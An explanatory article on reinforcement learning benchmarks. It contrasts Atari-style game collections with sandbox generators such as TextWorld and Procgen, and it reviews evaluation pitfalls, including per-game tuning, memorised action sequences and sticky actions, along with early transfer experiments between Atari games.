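# Sandbox and collection benchmarks for measuring generalisation and transfer in reinforcement learning

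## Two ways to build a reinforcement learning benchmark

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers compare reinforcement learning methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring. Many of these tasks are video games, because games run fast, score automatically and cause no damage when the program fails.

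A collection benchmark puts a fixed set of separately designed games behind one interface. The best known uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A sandbox environment generates many games from one set of rules and objects. Scores from the two kinds of benchmark look alike but are evidence for different things, especially about whether an agent has learned something it can use outside the tasks it trained on.

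### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. A very small game from *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the other terms. *TextWorld* introduced a system for generating games that people play by reading and typing. In this game, the player stands in a kitchen with a table and a closed fridge that has an apple inside. The goal is to eat the apple.

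At each turn the game prints text describing the room, which is the agent's observation. The agent replies with a command such as "open fridge", which is its action. The game then updates the room, prints new text and returns a number called the reward, which might be 1 on the turn when the agent eats the apple and 0 on every other turn. Eating the apple also ends the episode, and the next episode starts with the fridge closed again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen. Learning means changing the policy to earn more reward.

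"More" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The usual one is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortest solution to the kitchen game (open the fridge, take the apple, eat it) reaches the reward on the third action, for a return of 0.81. A player who opens the fridge, shuts it and starts over wins on the fifth action and gets about 0.66. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also interprets γ as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the game will stop at the next step.

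The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In the kitchen example, a state is a list of facts: the player is in the kitchen, the apple is in the fridge, and the fridge is closed. The "open" rule applies to any closed container in the same room as the player and replaces the fact "closed" with "open". A game's mechanics are rules like this one, which determine what objects do and how actions change the state.

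The agent does not see the whole list. While the fridge is shut, the text need not mention an apple inside it. Most games hide something in this way, so they are modelled as *partially observable* Markov decision processes. To act well, the agent may have to remember what it saw earlier.

### Generalisation and transfer

An agent that has eaten the apple a thousand times in the same kitchen may have learned how containers work, or it may only have memorised three commands. Its score there is the same either way, so the only way to find out is to test it somewhere else.

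Generalisation is good performance in situations that training did not include. Murphy's overview distinguishes generalisation across the states of one decision process from generalisation across different processes. Reinforcement learning research long used the word for the first form. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers the second. The strict version of this second form, zero-shot generalisation, is performance on a new task with no further training on that task.

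Transfer is a broader idea, covering any help or harm that earlier training on one task gives to learning or performance on another. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the helpful case as shared sub-skills that speed up learning on the target task, and the harmful case as interference, where competing objectives make performance worse. Côté and colleagues recount an early example of helpful transfer, in which Narasimhan and colleagues trained an agent in a text game with four rooms and a vocabulary of 84 words, then moved the part of its network that reads text into a copy of the game with the rooms and paths shuffled. The agent learned the shuffled house faster than one trained from scratch. Because it went on training in the new house, this result shows transfer, but not how well the agent would have performed there before any further training.

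### Three claims about generality

Someone who reports that a method "works across many games" may mean any of three things, and the difference is easy to lose.

The weakest claim is that an algorithm works on many games when it trains from scratch on each. Only the procedure and its settings carry over. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Arcade Learning Environment* by tuning their methods on five Atari games and then training them separately on each of fifty others. The standard has risen considerably since. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, point to DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It still learned a separate policy for each task, and a policy learned on one task may be useless on another.

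Procgen tests a different claim, that one trained policy works on new levels. A level is one layout of a game, with the rules unchanged. Procgen is a suite of 16 games whose levels come from a generator. The policy trains on 200 levels and is scored on the full range that the generator can produce.

The most ambitious claim is that one trained policy can handle new rules or a game it has never played. Even small changes can break a policy, as researchers have seen when switching an Atari game to another of its built-in modes. Recent progress has been uneven. Luo, Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a small model learned from expert programs on two or three browser games and then played others. On an opening task in each of two new games, it succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, while the best alternative results were 19 and 12. On a longer task in the same games, it made about as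 much progress as the best alternative in one (58.0% against 59.6%) and much more in the other (39.4% against 24.3%).

Readers confuse these claims because results often fall between them. Gamer, an agent from the same year, had trained on thousands of hours of play, much of it in the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*. On two of the game's side quests that were held out of training, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6% over the last two stages of training, in which it learned first from annotated play and then by reinforcement learning. Gamer already knew the game well, so this result shows generalisation to new tasks under known rules. Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained a single network on 41 Atari games, then trained it further on five new ones before testing it on them. That experiment measured transfer rather than zero-shot play, which is the most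 ambitious claim.

### The distinction as the TextWorld paper drew it

Côté and colleagues situated their own system by contrasting collections with sandboxes. They wrote that the Atari collection had led to human-level play by learning agents but did little for research on generalisation and transfer, because its games are "too distinct" from one another. In a sandbox, games emerge from a set of underlying world mechanics. Their best-known example is *SimCity*, a city-building game in which the player zones land and lays roads, and the simulation's rules determine how the city develops. Every city is different, but all follow the same rules, so someone who has run one has learned a lot about running the next.

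They saw two benefits in this. The games that a sandbox generates share components, so an agent may be able to use what it learns in one game in another. The builder can also use a program to produce variants of graded difficulty and arrange them into a curriculum, an ordering of training tasks that usually runs from easy to hard. The most similar system they named was MazeBase, which generates small games on a two-dimensional grid out of obstacles, pushable blocks, switches and goals.

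Côté and colleagues' remark about Atari deserves some caution, because they were introducing a sandbox and ran no experiment on the point. Their evidence was that most Atari research trains a separate agent for each game, but that is a fact about how people use the collection. Bellemare and colleagues had listed transfer learning among the problems it poses. They also wanted varied games made by other people to guard against experimenter's bias, the distortion that arises when researchers design the tasks on which their own methods are judged. A sandbox gives up some of that protection. Côté and colleagues seem to have shared this concern, since they shipped TextWorld with a list of 50 text games by human authors as an additional test. The three simple agents they tried scored zero on many of these games.

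### A family of decision processes

The same contrast has a compact mathematical form. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, were thinking of a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. They proposed a function that takes a context c and returns a whole decision process:

M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, ρ_c)

The states and actions are the same for every value of c, but the transition rules, rewards and starting states may all depend on c, which stays constant within an episode. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) follows common usage in calling c the context and the process it produces a task. According to Kirk and colleagues, c in a benchmark can be a random seed, an identifier or a list of parameters.

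The three claims can then be distinguished. Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in M(c), and let L(c) be the policy that an algorithm L produces by training on M(c). To show that an algorithm works on many games, a researcher averages J(L(c), c) over the games, with the same c in training and testing. To show that a policy generalises, the researcher trains a single π on one set of contexts and averages J(π, c) over others. This tests generalisation to new levels if only the starting layout ρ_c differs between the two sets, and to new rules if T_c or R_c differs.

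In a collection, the context c is a title. Atari fits the definition easily, since every game in the suite has the same 128 bytes of memory, 160-by-210-pixel screen and 18 joystick actions. But no one designed one game's T_c to relate to another's. For example, pulling the joystick down steers the submarine in *Seaquest* and does nothing in *Beam Rider*. Hallak and colleagues noted that a learner that can see which of K contexts it faces, and can assume nothing further, can simply learn K separate models, which is more or less what Atari researchers have done.

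In a sandbox, c is a setting of parameters, such as the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest, and the transition rules come from a shared set. For example, "open" works on a fridge in one TextWorld game and on a chest in another. Parameter values also have an order, unlike titles such as *Tennis*, *Pitfall!* and *Space Invaders*. A game with seven rooms lies between one with five and one with ten, and a game with twenty lies beyond both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses this order to split its test contexts into those inside and outside the training range.

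The formalism does not guarantee this shared structure. Kirk and colleagues point out that one could write down families of processes in which generalising to a new context is impossible without prior knowledge of it. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives an example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot tell which one it is in, every policy earns one half on average, so training cannot help. A benchmark that varies its rules or goals therefore has to let the agent find out what has changed. Atari games look different from one another, and TextWorld can print the goal at the start.

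### Where actual benchmarks fall

Few benchmarks are pure examples of either kind. The useful question is how much the tasks share by design.

| Benchmark | What c picks out | What the tasks share | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari suite | A game title | Screen format and joystick | Collection |
| Atari game modes | A built-in setting of one title | Controls, most objects, many of the rules | Small families inside a collection |
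| Sonic | A hand-made level from one series of platform games | Movement physics and most objects | Between the two |
| Procgen | One of 16 titles, then a seed for the level | All the rules within a title; little between titles | A collection of 16 level generators |
| TextWorld | Settings for map, objects, quest and wording | One stock of logical rules | Sandbox |

Procgen is hard to classify. Kirk and colleagues treat each of its 16 games as a separate family, so a policy trained on one game is tested on new levels of that game and never on the other 15. Researchers can also choose only a level's seed and can't directly control what it contains, whereas TextWorld lets them adjust many settings.

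A benchmark nearer the sandbox end is also not necessarily a broader test. Kirk and colleagues classify Procgen's contexts as changing the starting state and appearance of the game but not its rules, and Atari's modes as changing the rules as well. They say TextWorld can vary all of these and the rewards, but that building a meaningful test that does so would take significant work.

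## What scores on the Atari collection measure

Atari became the standard collection benchmark because of the Arcade Learning Environment, software by Bellemare and colleagues that lets one program play hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Under their original rules, a score shows whether a learning method works on games its designers did not use to adjust it, but not whether a trained policy can cope with anything new. Researchers have often relaxed those rules since, so many published Atari scores are weaker evidence than they look.

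### One interface for every game

The software runs Stella, an emulator of the console. Each second of play has 60 frames. The agent receives each frame as a grid of coloured pixels and chooses one of 18 joystick actions, which combine three positions on each of two axes with the button up or down. The reward is the change in the game's score since the previous frame. An episode starts when the software resets the game and stops when the game ends or, in the original experiments, after five minutes of play. Without the time limit, an agent could play *Tennis* forever by refusing to serve.

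The agent isn't told the rules, and it has the same 18 actions even in games that ignore most of them. *Pong* and *Breakout* originally used a paddle (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*), but the software gives them the joystick's actions too. A method that can play one game can therefore start on another with no change to its code, which makes it practical to test on dozens.

Most agents learn by maximising a discounted return, but researchers report the plain sum of rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 1. Because the score therefore measures something slightly different from what the agent was trying to maximise, Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends stating the values of γ used for both training and evaluation.

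### Why Bellemare and colleagues wanted other people's games

Bellemare and colleagues required that tasks for judging general ability be varied enough to support a claim of generality, that each be interesting enough to represent problems that arise in practice, and that they be made by an independent party to avoid experimenter's bias.

Bellemare and colleagues considered it flawed "by definition" to judge general competence on a few parametrised problems, meaning tasks with adjustable numbers. A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it does well on those tasks may end up with a method that suits only them, a problem they called method overfitting. Such a test also doesn't show how much expert work it takes to adapt the method to a different kind of problem. They noted that researchers supplied most of the tasks in the competitions of the day, so familiar ones kept reappearing,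 such as Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill.

*Pong* illustrates the hoped-for benefit of using games that were not designed to test learning algorithms. Researchers had built their own versions, with simple physics and games of 200 to 1,000 steps. The Atari version can last 10,000 steps, and its paddle responds so irregularly that predicting its position requires knowing the player's last 18 actions.

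The argument is strong against claims of general competence, and it also applies to sandboxes. It is weaker against narrower claims. For example, testing whether an agent can handle a larger maze requires a maze of adjustable size, and a collection of unrelated games will not help.

### Tuned on five games, tested on fifty

Every learning method has settings that a person must choose, such as how large a correction to make after each mistake and how often to try a random action. Bellemare and colleagues chose theirs using the games *Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. For the test, they started from the 381 Atari titles listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the emulator and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 of those at random.

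On each game, a new agent trained from scratch for 5,000 episodes. The researchers then switched learning off and averaged its score over 500 more episodes. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times per game.

Write L_θ for an algorithm L with settings θ. The researchers chose a value θ* on the five tuning games, and for each test game c they measured

J(L_θ*(c), c)

The test games were not used to choose the settings θ*, so this is a fair test of the method and its settings. But each policy is still trained and scored on the same game c, so a good result on *River Raid* shows only that the method can learn *River Raid*.

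The researchers compared five ways of turning the screen into inputs for a simple learner, and one of them, DISCO, did not hold up. DISCO found objects by removing the background and sorting the moving shapes into classes. It then gave the learner the position of each object and the relative position and velocity of pairs of objects. This was meant to let an agent apply what it learned about one car hitting the chicken in *Freeway* to all ten cars.

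DISCO beat random play on all five tuning games. In *Asterix*, for example, it scored 755 against 288. Bellemare and colleagues judged its performance on these games reasonable, although it scored lowest of the five methods on three of them. It did far worse on the 50 test games, falling below random play in 18. It scored zero in *River Raid* and *Time Pilot*, where random play averaged 1,609 and 3,459. BASS, a cruder method that recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the screen, fell below random play in seven of the test games. Across all 55 games, BASS was significantly better than DISCO in 48 and significantly worse in five.

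Bellemare and colleagues illustrated the idea behind DISCO with *Freeway* and *Seaquest*, both of which were tuning games. That may be part of the explanation, since both have a few kinds of object with distinct shapes. Even in *Seaquest*, DISCO mistook the oxygen gauge for a fish.

### Putting many games on one scale

A good score is about 30 in *Freeway* and many thousands in *Asterix*, so raw scores can't be averaged. Researchers have settled on the human-normalised score:

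(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human reference player. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports raw scores in *Amidar* of 6 for random play, 1,720 for the human and 1,269 for DQN, the 2015 agent that first combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network to reach human level on many Atari games. DQN's normalised score is therefore 0.74, while DreamerV3's raw score of 3,612 normalises to 2.10.

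The human reference player is weaker than the word "superhuman" suggests. Farebrother and Castro describe the player as a single expert, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a beginner. The 2019 study put human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games, on the same scale. The median record was about 44, while Rainbow, then the leading agent, had a median of about 2.

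A single game can also distort an average over games. In the 2013 results, one method seemed far ahead on the mean because of *Zaxxon* alone. Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

### Settings that have seen the test

By 2017, hundreds of papers had used the Arcade Learning Environment, and their results were often not comparable. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some researchers had tuned their settings on the whole suite and others separately on each game. When settings are tuned on each game, no game is new to the method. The score then shows how well the method can do with expert tuning on every game, which may be worth knowing but isn't what the original test measured. They recommended returning to the practice of tuning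 on some games and testing on others. Eight years later, Castro reported that this practice had become less common.

Tuning can determine which method appears better. Castro recounts that SimPLe's developers reported that it beat Rainbow when each agent had only 100,000 actions to learn from. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that budget, and it clearly beat SimPLe. When Farebrother and Castro added continuous joystick movement to the Atari software, SAC, a popular algorithm for continuous control, scored far below DQN. They thought the most likely reason was that researchers had tuned DQN for Atari but had not yet tuned SAC for it.

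In games with several lives, some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses one, and others wait until the game is over. Castro showed that this choice has a large effect on DQN's scores. Two common software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default and two others do not, so researchers can follow different rules without having chosen them.

Machado and colleagues also objected to reporting the score of an agent's best policy from training. In *Centipede*, one method scored high early in training and then collapsed, which its best score did not reflect. They proposed reporting the average over the last 100 episodes of training, so that an agent must still be playing well at the end.

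### Memorised action sequences

The Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well without using the screen, by finding a good sequence of button presses and repeating it.

Some of the researchers behind the environment built an algorithm, the Brute, to show how well an agent could score by memorising action sequences. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has tried. Because nothing is random, trying an action once at some point in the tree shows its effect there. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, then plays it, occasionally making a random move in search of a better one. In an early comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on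 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. On each frame, the console carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and otherwise repeats the action it carried out on the previous frame. Agents usually hold each choice for four frames, so the chance that a new choice has no effect is only one in 256 (0.25⁴). Most delays last only a frame or so. A person would barely notice them, but one late jump can put the game in a state where the rest of a memorised list of actions no longer works.

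They trained the Brute and DQN on the five original tuning games with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
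| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With sticky actions, its scores fell to roughly those reported for random play in 2013, which were 288 in *Asterix* and 156 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores hardly changed. Machado and colleagues tested DQN and a second learning method on 60 games and saw lower scores in only three: *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*.

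There are simpler alternatives to sticky actions, but they have drawbacks. Many researchers began each episode with a random number of idle steps. This changes nothing in *Freeway*, and the game is still fully predictable after the idle steps, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds uncertainty throughout the episode, but in *Q\*bert* a single wrong hop sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent drifting towards the edge can still change course.

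Sticky actions show that a policy responds to what is on the screen, but not that it would cope with different layouts or rules, because the agent still trains and scores on the same version of the game. The 2017 release also gave access to the console's mode and difficulty switches, which change the game.

### Where the scores stand

People often call Atari "saturated", and on the usual measures it nearly is. DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, which beat the human reference even on the hardest games, including four where every earlier deep learning agent had failed. But the full results in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) list Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames, which is about 47 years of play at normal speed. In *Alien*, it scored 3,094 after one billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion.

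Training an agent now takes much less computing power. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark et al., 2025) reported an interquartile mean of 7.6 on 60 games after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, with training that took under 12 hours on a high-end desktop computer. That score is far above the human reference but well below the typical world record. Some agents pass the reference with very little data. In a test that allows 100,000 actions, or less than two hours of play, *NASDAQ* (2026) lists mean normalised scores from 0.54 for a version of Rainbow to 1.25 for DreamerV3.

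*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games that other researchers had singled out for slow progress. Wayfarer learns from one continuous stream of play and uses the same settings for every game. After an ordinary budget of 200 million frames with sticky actions, its mean normalised score was 0.54 and its median 0.69. It beat the earlier agents that also learn from a single stream and matched DreamerV3, which plays several copies of a game at once. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in *Pitfall!*, in which the player explores a hazardous jungle.

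Agent57's success in 2020 is consistent with Wayfarer's difficulties in 2026, because Agent57 had 450 times as much play to learn from. Whether Atari is solved depends on how much practice an agent is allowed and which games are included.

Wayfarer also provides rare evidence of generalisation inside a single Atari game. It learns short skills that the agent can choose like single actions. Lintunen and Machado took two skills from a point when the agent had seen only the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and tried them in rooms it had never entered. One still moved right and went down ladders. The other still moved left along ropes, and also used a pole that resembled one. Both avoided deadly skulls. The researchers picked these examples by hand and describe the evidence as anecdotal, so it shows that such reuse can happen but not how often.

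In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote programs that play Atari games and improved them through interaction. The programs outscored PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on all six games tried, but PPO had only 100,000 steps of training, so the result is weak evidence of how they compare with agents given a full training budget. *AtariBench* (2026) compared models that take in both images and text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with agents trained for one game each. The specialised agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games. Episodes lasted 30 seconds and did not use sticky actions, so it is unclear how much the specialised agents relied on repeating exact action sequences.

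### Why some researchers still defend the suite

Castro argues that Atari is still useful because the goal was always to learn which methods work and why, so that they can be used elsewhere. He accepts that it may no longer be useful if the goal is to play Atari well. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, whereas many newer suites come from reinforcement learning researchers. The games vary widely, reviewers know them well, and other researchers keep extending the software. Lintunen and Machado also defend their choice of games on the ground that they were designed independently of reinforcement learning research.

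Castro defends the suite but wants researchers to return to separate tuning and test games and to pay closer attention to individual games. When he compared DQN with Rainbow, the ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset of games. Results in *NASDAQ* also vary by game, with DreamerV3 beating the NASDAQ agent by 398 to 35 in *Bank Heist* but losing to it by 10 to 17 in *Breakout*. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms on small training budgets does not predict their ranking on large ones, and that a line of research reached incorrect conclusions as a result.

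The designers of *Seaquest* knew nothing about reinforcement learning, but their independence is less of a safeguard against overfitting than it once was. Researchers have spent more than a decade keeping the ideas that raised Atari scores and dropping the ones that did not. Even a new method tuned on five games and tested on fifty uses components that earlier researchers chose based on results from all of those games, so a convincing test of generality now has to include environments outside the collection.

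Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, used a neural network as the learning rule instead of writing one by hand, and improved it using the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games. (Their system, DiscoRL, is unrelated to the 2013 DISCO method.) They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, neither of which had been used to discover it. The rule performed well on both, and later also worked in the dungeon game *NetHack*. A second version, discovered using Procgen and DMLab-30 as well as Atari, was stronger.

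Oh and colleagues' evaluation on Procgen and DMLab-30 repeats the 2013 experiment, with the whole Atari suite in place of the five tuning games. They call the evaluation "zero-shot", but the term applies only to the learning rule, which did not change. Each agent still learned its new game from scratch.

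## Why skills rarely transfer between distinct games

Oh and colleagues carried a learning rule from one set of games to another, but every agent still began its new game with an untrained network. Researchers have also tried carrying over the network itself, hoping that an agent trained on *Pong* will learn *Breakout* faster. On Atari the gains have usually been modest, and in some games earlier training has slowed learning. Networks trained on many commercial games now show some skill in new games, though the clearest cases involve games that resemble those they were trained on.

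### What two games have to share

Training on one game can help with another only if part of what the network computes is still useful there. That depends on what the games look like, what their actions do, how the games respond to those actions (their dynamics) and what earns reward. *Breakout* and *Freeway* show how much even two very simple Atari games can differ. The rules below follow *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022).

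| | *Breakout* | *Freeway* |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A paddle, a ball and a wall of six layers of coloured bricks | A chicken and ten lanes of traffic |
| Actions | Left and right move the paddle | Up and down move the chicken |
| Dynamics | The ball bounces off the paddle at an angle that depends on where it lands, and speeds up as play goes on | Vehicles drive along their lanes, and a collision knocks the chicken back |
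| Rewards | Points for every brick | A point for every completed crossing |
| End of the game | The player has lost five balls | 2 minutes and 16 seconds have passed |

Low-level vision is the skill most likely to transfer from *Breakout* to *Freeway*, since both games require the agent to detect small coloured shapes and the direction they are moving. Most of the agent's other skills are useless or harmful in *Freeway*. It has learned when to move left and right, but the chicken in *Freeway* moves only up and down, and nothing in the agent's training distinguished those two actions. It has also learned to intercept a moving ball, which is the wrong response to cars it must avoid. The value of staying alive differs too, because good play prolongs a game of *Breakout*, while *Freeway* lasts the same time however well the agent plays.

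Newer games have this problem too. In their survey of AI for games, Luo and colleagues suggest that a network's visual part may handle a change of appearance more easily than its controller handles a switch from discrete buttons to mouse movements that depend on where the camera points.

Most transfer methods assume that something specific stays the same between tasks, and the 2022 paper by Rusu and colleagues sorts them by that assumption. Some assume that only the visuals change. Others assume that the rules stay fixed while the reward changes, or that the two tasks have overlapping states and similar dynamics. *Breakout* and *Freeway* meet none of these conditions.

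Designers can also build shared structure into a benchmark. In *Avalon*, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) created 20 survival tasks, such as climbing, hunting and building a bridge, that differ only in the world around the agent. The actions, physics and reward (the change in the agent's energy) are the same in every task. They expected this to make generalisation more feasible than it is between Atari's "disjoint" tasks.

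### How a local change in the rules spreads

Many Atari agents, DQN among them, do not learn a policy directly. They learn a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The agent picks the action with the highest value. Each value depends on the rewards and states that follow, and so on the whole decision process. As Rusu and colleagues point out, a difference in dynamics or rewards confined to a few states can therefore change values everywhere.

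Suppose that in a simplified version of *Freeway* the chicken always walks upwards, crosses one lane per step and earns a reward of 1 for crossing the tenth lane, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, standing in front of the last lane has a value of 1, while standing at the kerb has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, because the reward is nine steps further away.

Now change one rule in one lane. Half the time, a car in the last lane hits the chicken and sends it back to the kerb. The value v of standing in front of that lane becomes

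v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9⁹v)

where the second term is the chance of starting again from the kerb. Solving this gives v ≈ 0.61, and the kerb is now worth about 0.23. The values of all ten positions have dropped by 39%, although nothing has changed in the first nine lanes.

The right policy in *Freeway* has not changed, since the chicken should still walk upwards. An agent could reuse its policy without loss, but if it reused its values it would have ten to correct. Between *Breakout* and *Freeway*, the rules differ everywhere and the right policy differs too.

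### Interference when one network learns several games

In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a single DQN on eight Atari games at once. It played a few of them reasonably well, including *Boxing* and *Enduro*, but made little or no progress on others, including *Breakout* and *Pong*. Learning some games clearly interfered with learning others. They suspected this was partly because the scale of the values differs between games. Giving each game its own final layers hardly helped.

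Their remedy was to have the network copy actions instead of values. They first trained a separate expert DQN on each game. They then turned each expert's values into probabilities,

π_E(a | s) = exp(Q_E(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_E(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in the game and the constant τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best one. Finally, they trained one student network to match these probabilities in all eight games. A probability lies between 0 and 1 whatever the game's scoring, so no game could swamp the others.

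The student's average score was between 59% and 288% of the expert's in seven of the eight games, and 28% in *Seaquest*, where the expert itself was weak. The student had the same architecture as the DQN that had failed, so limited network capacity cannot explain that failure. The difficulty was learning all eight games from reward at the same time, so a poor result from such training is weak evidence that the games are incompatible.

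### Three early transfer experiments on Atari

Negative transfer occurs when training on one game makes the next slower to learn than it would have been from scratch. It is the counterpart of interference, which affects games learned together. From 2015 to 2017, three groups of researchers looked for transfer between Atari games, and all three found cases where earlier training helped and cases where it hurt.

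Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger student network on 13 games, removed its output layer and used the remaining layers to initialise a DQN on each of seven new games. After three million frames of *Breakout*, the pretrained network scored 216, against 29 for one that started with random weights. In *Video Pinball*, the scores were 95,949 and 6,780. Scores in *Star Gunner* also improved greatly, but mainly with a second version of the student, which had been trained to reproduce the experts' internal features as well as their actions. Pretraining helped a little early in training on *Krull* and *Road Runner*, and hardly helped on *Gopher*. It hurt performance on *Robotank*, where the pretrained networks scored about 23 after ten million frames and the randomly initialised one scored 34.

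The researchers offered plausible reasons. *Pong*, one of the 13 games, involves keeping a ball in play with a paddle, as do *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. *Robotank* was the only game with a first-person view in three dimensions.

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, wanted to protect old skills while learning new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a trained network simply continues training on the new game, overwrites what it learned before. They instead froze the first network, which they called a column, and added a second column with random weights for the second game. Each layer i of the new column receives the output of the layer below it in both columns:

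h_i⁽²⁾ = f(W_i h_{i−1}⁽²⁾ + U_i h_{i−1}⁽¹⁾)

Here h_i⁽²⁾ is the output of layer i in the new column, W_i and U_i are weights learned on the new game, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Training U_i lets the new column use, alter or ignore the old features.

The source games were *Pong*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest*, and the target games were 12 others picked at random. Transfer was measured as the area under the learning curve, which is the average score over the whole of training, as a percentage of the area for a network trained only on the target game. With one source game, the progressive network averaged 132%, with a median of 112%, about the same as fine-tuning the whole network (133% and 110%). Using all three source games raised the progressive network's average only to 141%. Adding a frozen column with random weights gave 96%, so the gains came from what the old columns had learned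 and not just from a bigger network.

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) used the same source and target games but automatically selected which parts of the network to reuse. The network had four layers of ten small modules. The method scored 64 paths on the first game, each passing through a few modules per layer, and copied the high-scoring paths with small random changes. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trained the modules along the paths. The method then froze the modules on the best path, reset the rest and evolved new paths for the second game.

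On the same kind of measure, where 1 means no gain over training from scratch, PathNet averaged 1.33 across 36 pairs of games and fine-tuning averaged 1.16. Much of the gain came from one pair, *River Raid* followed by *Robotank*, on which PathNet scored 6.86. Without that pair, the averages fall to 1.17 for PathNet and about 1.05 for fine-tuning. In 11 of the 36 pairs, PathNet learned more slowly than a network trained from scratch. The comparison also favoured PathNet, because Fernando and colleagues reported the best run from a search, which covered 243 runs for PathNet but only 45 for the other methods.

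*Robotank* was thus the clearest failure in one experiment and by far the biggest success in another. *Star Gunner* had the opposite results, as pretraining helped enormously in *Actor-Mimic*, but under PathNet agents learned it at between a quarter and a half of the normal rate after each of the three source games. The experiments used different source games and learning algorithms, so these results do not contradict each other. But they are evidence against explaining each outcome by how similar the games look. On that reasoning, *Robotank*, a first-person tank game, should have gained nothing from *River Raid*, which is viewed from above.

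Machado and colleagues criticised the first two experiments for covering only about a dozen games, which tend to be similar, and for usually needing an expert network before transfer could begin. They also objected that these methods mix up the network's representation of the screen and its policy, which might transfer separately. *Actor-Mimic* drew 19 of its 20 games from the 29 on which DQN had already beaten the human reference player. These games are easy for reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for the rest of the suite.

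The claim about similarity is harder to assess because neither side had a way to measure it. In their 2016 paper, Rusu and colleagues thought that some pairs of Atari games had no discernible overlap. They even doubted whether *Pong* could help with *Breakout*, because the paddle moves vertically in *Pong* and horizontally in *Breakout*.

### What a result of zero can mean

If a network trained on one game learns a second game exactly as fast as an untrained one, the games may have nothing useful in common, or they may have a lot in common that the method failed to exploit. Help and harm may also have cancelled out, for example if old visual features sped up learning while old habits of movement slowed it down. The score depends on both the games and the method, so it can't distinguish between these explanations on its own.

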